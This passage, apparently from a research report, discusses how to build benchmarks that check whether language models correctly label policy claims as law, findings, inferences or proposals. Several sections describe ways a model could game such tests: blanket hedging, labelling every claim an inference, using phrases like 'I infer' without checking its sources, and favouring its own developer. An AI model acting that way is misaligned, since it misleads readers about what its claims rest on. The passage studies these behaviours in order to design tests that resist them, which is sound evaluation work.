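Metropolitansky and Larson found an error of the first kind when they checked their own evaluation. A model had turned "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" into a plain statement about light. Claimify's decomposition instructions include a critical requirement to keep any attribution to a particular person. But the separate prompt for checking whether claims follow from the text makes an exception, instructing the model to ignore phrases like "According to" followed by a citation. Under that exception, "According to [3], developers must accept embedded evaluators" would support "Developers must accept embedded evaluators", even if source 3 is an essay. A label test should remove the exception.

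The last row of the table resembles an example from Tran, Mai and Le's *CREDENCE* (2026). They split "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the crash and one about the website. The two claims get perfect scores for atomicity (one assertion per claim) and for keeping names and numbers, even though they omit that the crash caused the outage. Their rule flags any claim with an adverbial clause for splitting, including conditional "if" clauses, so "Developers must accept evaluators if the bill passes" could lose its condition and become an unconditional duty.

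A safer format keeps the qualifiers attached to the claim but lists them separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) records a core statement and then its time, place, cause, source or other limits. For New York's duty, the core would be "New York's Act requires a safety framework", with one qualifier for the start date and another for the developers it covers. An expert can then mark the date as wrong and the rest as right. The core and each qualifier count equally, so a claim with the wrong start date would still score two-thirds. That is too generous for a compliance note, so legal status should count for more. TriQua also extracts only objective facts, so it would need the same change as Claimify to keep proposals and inferences.

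After splitting a text into claims, the designer should check that the original supports each claim and that the claims together support the original. The first check catches a lost hedge, because "Audits may reduce incidents" does not support "Audits reduce incidents". It misses an added hedge, because "Audits reduce incidents" does support "Audits may reduce incidents". The completeness score in *DecMetrics* (2025) covers the second check by estimating the probability that the claims together support the original, so an added hedge should lower the score.

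Some sentences are too ambiguous to split. One of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples begins "According to CNN" and ends with a prediction that solar power could dominate the US electricity grid. A reader can't tell whether the prediction is CNN's or the writer's. Claimify discards such sentences, which made up at most 5.4% of the total with any model they tested. In a label test, these sentences should count as failures, because the draft didn't show who was making the claim.

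Bullet points cause a similar problem. "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a description of what a company did, depending on the line that introduces the list. The splitter's input therefore needs to include headings and introductory lines as well as the sentence.

### Labelling a given text or marking a new draft

A labelling test, like the existing labelled corpora, gives every system the same text to label, so it costs little to run and makes systems easy to compare. It shows whether a model can recognise a proposal, but not whether the model clearly identifies proposals in a brief it writes.

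In a drafting test, each system writes different claims, and most of its marks are in the wording ("would require", "one study found") instead of in tags. Experts then have to answer two questions about each claim:

- From the draft alone, what type would a reader take it to be?
- Given the sources and the date, what type is it?

Questions about how a claim reads should be answered by people who don't already know its true type, because someone who knows that embedded evaluators are only a proposal may read the draft too charitably. If the source is Amodei's essay, the test records "Developers must accept embedded evaluators" as a proposal presented as law. The results go in a table of true type against apparent type, as in a labelling test, so the same scores work for both tests.

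To catch systems that leave out difficult claims, the designer should list in advance the points that a useful brief must cover, such as the most likely reading of an untested penalty clause, and count how many each draft omits. The designer should also run each task several times, because the same prompt can produce different drafts.

### Getting experts to agree

Metropolitansky and Larson's annotation study gives some idea of the work involved. Three annotators decided whether each of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.44 in their first practice round, rose to 0.54 in the second after they discussed their disagreements, and reached 0.72 in the final round. The annotators also recorded whether they were confident. Alpha was 0.86 on the 82% of final sentences where both annotators were confident.

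Practice rounds and confidence ratings are worth copying. Agreement would probably be harder to reach on four types than on a yes-or-no question, particularly where a sentence interprets a statute. The designer should also report agreement for each type, because near-perfect agreement on statutes could hide disagreement about inferences.

The study's way of settling disagreements is less suitable for a benchmark. One author was also an annotator, and when that author disagreed with a colleague in the final round, the author's label was used. In a benchmark, a third expert should decide, and the designer should keep the original labels so that users can see which claims the experts disagreed on. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), a test with 600 policy cases, uses only one expert's labels, so agreement between experts can't be measured.

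### What each mistake costs

Suppose experts have labelled 100 claims: 30 statements of law, 30 findings, 25 inferences and 15 proposals. System A makes 10 mistakes, all of them proposals labelled as law. System B makes 15, all of them inferences labelled as findings. System A is more accurate, with 90% of labels correct against 85%.

A compliance officer would probably still prefer B. With A, 10 of the 40 claims labelled "law" are only proposals, so a reader who acts on the label will be wrong a quarter of the time. With B, every claim labelled "law" is law, though the reader will trust some of the writer's conclusions too much.

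Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. A cost-weighted score instead gives each kind of mistake its own cost and adds them up:

total cost = Σ n_ij × c_ij,

where n_ij is the number of claims of type i that the system labelled as type j, and c_ij is the cost of that mistake. Suppose that labelling a proposal as law costs 10 and labelling an inference as a finding costs 3. System A's total is 10 × 10 = 100, and system B's is 15 × 3 = 45.

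The penalty for each kind of mistake is a judgment about how readers will use the brief, so different users will choose different penalties. In this example, B does better whenever the penalty for labelling a proposal as law is more than 1.5 times the penalty for labelling an inference as a finding, so the exact numbers don't matter. A published test should include the full table of mistakes so that users can apply their own penalties.

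Macro F1, the usual score for such tasks, would miss the difference. It is about 84% for both systems.

The example is also too small to establish that A is more accurate. If the two systems were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as 10 mistakes to 15 would still arise by chance about 42% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger because mistakes cluster. A system that misreads one bill may get ten claims wrong in the same brief. A test therefore needs many separate briefs as well as many claims.

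### Labelling everything an inference

A third system might label all 100 claims as inferences and get 25 right. It would get a perfect score if the test counted only mistakes that make a claim look more settled than it is, even though readers would learn nothing from its labels.

Two separate error rates show the problem. The *overclaiming* rate is the share of inferences and proposals that the system labels as law or findings. The *underclaiming* rate is the share of law and findings that it labels as inferences or proposals. The penalties below assume a penalty of 1 for each of the third system's mistakes.

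| System | Accuracy | Overclaiming | Underclaiming | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0 of 60 | 100 |
| B | 85% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 0 of 60 | 45 |
| Everything an inference | 25% | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 (100%) | 75 |

The third system also labels 15 proposals as inferences, an error that counts as neither overclaiming nor underclaiming. It has a lower total cost than system A, but its underclaiming rate is so high that nobody should use it. The rates alone aren't enough either, because B overclaims more often than A but does less harm.

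Existing tests can also reward giving the same answer every time. In *Policy-as-Skill*, all 150 cases that test whether a model can detect conflicts between policies have the same correct answer, "needs review". A program that always gave that answer would score 100% on those cases and 45% on the whole test. The paper acknowledges that these cases are less useful for telling systems apart.

A drafting system could game a label test by putting "arguably" in front of every claim. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from a research organisation, suggests penalising a model for hedges that obscure its claims. It also suggests changing the evaluation methods periodically, because developers who train for a fixed score may raise it without improving what it was meant to measure.

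### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired test, the designer changes one fact and checks whether the model changes the label to match. A model that relies only on wording will fail this test.

| What changes | First version | Second version | What the draft should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | The governor has signed the bill | The bill awaits signature | Change from law to proposal |
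| Date of the brief | December 5, 2026 | January 2, 2027 | Change from "will require" to "requires" |
| Hedge in the source | Audits "may reduce" incidents | Audits "reduce" incidents | Stay a finding, but become more certain |
| Who supports the claim | A senator's opinion | A study's result | Change from a reported opinion to a finding |
| Who made the proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Change only the name |

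The two versions of a test item should differ in the source or the register entry, but the sentence to be labelled should stay the same. A classifier that sees only that sentence must then give both versions the same label, so it can't get both right when the correct label changes.

A pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. In the first row, a system that always answers "law" gets half the individual items right but none of the pairs. Someone who guesses at random between the two labels gets a quarter of the pairs right.

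The last row is a control in which the type should stay the same. Without controls, a system could score well by changing its label after every edit. Shah and colleagues' test of outdated standards used correct citations of old documents for a similar purpose. Forethought calls swaps of this kind "flip tests" and proposes using them to detect bias towards a model's own developer. Such bias matters in AI governance because the companies that build the models also propose laws.

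US rulemaking could supply real pairs of proposed and final provisions. In 6,954 rulemakings with both a proposed and a final rule, Spangher and colleagues matched the individual provisions and found that agencies had kept 80,246 unchanged, modified 12,466 and dropped 70,279. An unchanged provision has nearly the same content in both rules, but only the final version can bind anyone. A language model did the matching, so a person should check a sample. Someone would also need to add the date each final rule took effect and any later repeal or court order.

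### What the nearest benchmarks measure

The DOCKET project behind those figures also includes DOCKETBench, the existing benchmark closest in subject matter. It gives a model one of 558 proposed US rules and asks how the rule should change. An LLM judge then compares the model's comments with those the public submitted. According to Spangher and colleagues, only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a real commenter's, while 65–82% of their styles and ways of framing an argument did. For most models, the comments agreed most often with those from government bodies and least often with those from labour unions.

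The benchmark measures whose views a model reproduces, not whether it separates law from opinion, but its results are relevant to label tests. The models sounded like real commenters much more often than they made the same points. A model could likewise learn to write "I infer" and "one study found" in the right places without checking what supports its claims. A label test therefore has to compare each label with the sources.

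*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) is also related, but it doesn't test claim labels. It scores AI bills and model policies on attributes such as national security and industrial policy. These scores describe a proposal's subject, not whether a text presents it as a proposal.

Forethought's "pedantic mode" comes closest in purpose. A program would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, then score each one against sources. Models would lose points for statements that could be read in a false sense, even if another reading is true. "As Amodei argues, pausing AI development is infeasible" might lose points because it could be either reporting Amodei's view or endorsing it.

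Under this sketch, a pedantic model might leave out a policy writer's own conclusions and recommendations, because no source can confirm them. The sketch also describes a design but reports no results. Forethought suggests that developers start by building a version for a few subjects, and legal status would be a good candidate.

### Rating drafts against ICD 203

Intelligence agencies have rated written analysis for years. ODNI's *ICD 203* requires each agency to run a programme that evaluates its products against the analytic standards. ODNI's rating scale scores products from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on most of the nine standards. Two raters agree on a score, and a third checks it.

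Tim van Gelder, whose research group has studied the scale, described several problems with it in a 2019 blog post. One person's ratings were unreliable, but combining three independent ratings gave reasonably consistent results. There is also no independent measure of quality to check the ratings against.

His most relevant criticism concerns the third standard, which requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. To decide whether they have done so properly, a rater must work out what the assumptions are, which is hard. A tired rater may just look for phrases like "we assess" and award points for them. Language models produce such phrases easily, so this weakness would matter even more for machine-written drafts.

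Adding up the scores can also hide a serious failure on one standard. Eight standards are scored from 0 to 3, so the maximum is 24. A brief that scored 0 on separating facts from judgments and 3 on everything else would get 21, or 87.5%. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, but a brief without charts could then score 0 overall. Van Gelder prefers a rule suggested by a colleague, Mark Burgman, under which a report counts as excellent overall only if its reasoning is excellent and everything else is at least good. A label test could similarly fail any brief that presents a proposal as law, whatever its other scores.

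Van Gelder also points out that looking for specific faults can take less work than confirming every virtue. The claim-by-claim test above does this, since it counts identifiable mistakes instead of requiring a rater to judge how well a whole brief distinguishes its claims.

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapts the nine standards to AI systems, again with scores from 0 to 3. In its sample evaluation, a system gets credit for stating how many reports a summary draws on, linking to them, and having documentation of its data and assumptions. These features are useful, but a system that has them could still present a guess as a fact.

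The US Air Force unit behind Air University's open question about ICD 203 listed objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources as requirements. Paired tests that swap the party or company behind a proposal could cover much of the first two, and citation checks could cover the third. But a draft could meet all three and still blur facts and judgments, so ICD 203's third tradecraft standard, which covers that distinction, needs its own test.

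### When a model can replace the experts

Experts are slow and expensive, so most developers will want an LLM judge to do at least part of the scoring. Forethought estimated in 2025 that checking 30 pages, with five model calls for each sentence, would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. A lawyer would usually cost more.

A judge should first agree with experts about as well as they agree with one another, for every type of claim. Some judges come close on simpler tasks. In Metropolitansky and Larson's check of whether 80 claims followed from the text, GPT-4o disagreed with the researchers on 5. An older, specialised model disagreed on 32 or 12, depending on how much context it received. In a check of 52 pairs of claims from DOCKETBench, a person who hadn't seen the judge's answers agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.80. Neither task required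 labelling claims as law, finding, inference or proposal.

The kind of disagreement also matters. In three of its five mistakes, GPT-4o accepted claims that the text did not support. A judge for policy drafts needs a separate test on the most serious mistakes, because a random sample may contain very few of them. Even if the judge caught all 60 proposals presented as law in such a test, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%.

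The judge's mistakes also shouldn't favour one of the systems under test. The developer can check for this by comparing the judge with experts separately for each system, and can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different company. For legal status, a register should supply the answer wherever it can.

A judge that meets these conditions can estimate how often a system makes mistakes, as long as the developer corrects for its errors. If the judge flags a share s of the real mistakes and wrongly flags a share f of the correct labels, the true error rate p is

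p = (r − f) / (s − f),

where r is the share of all labels that it flags. A judge that catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of correct labels would flag 13.5% of labels when the true error rate is 10%. Experts have to measure s and f on a sample, and repeat the measurement when the drafting model or the kind of document changes.

The correction applies only to averages. In that example, a third of the flagged labels would be correct and a tenth of the real mistakes would go unflagged, so a person should still check every statement of a legal duty before a compliance officer relies on it.
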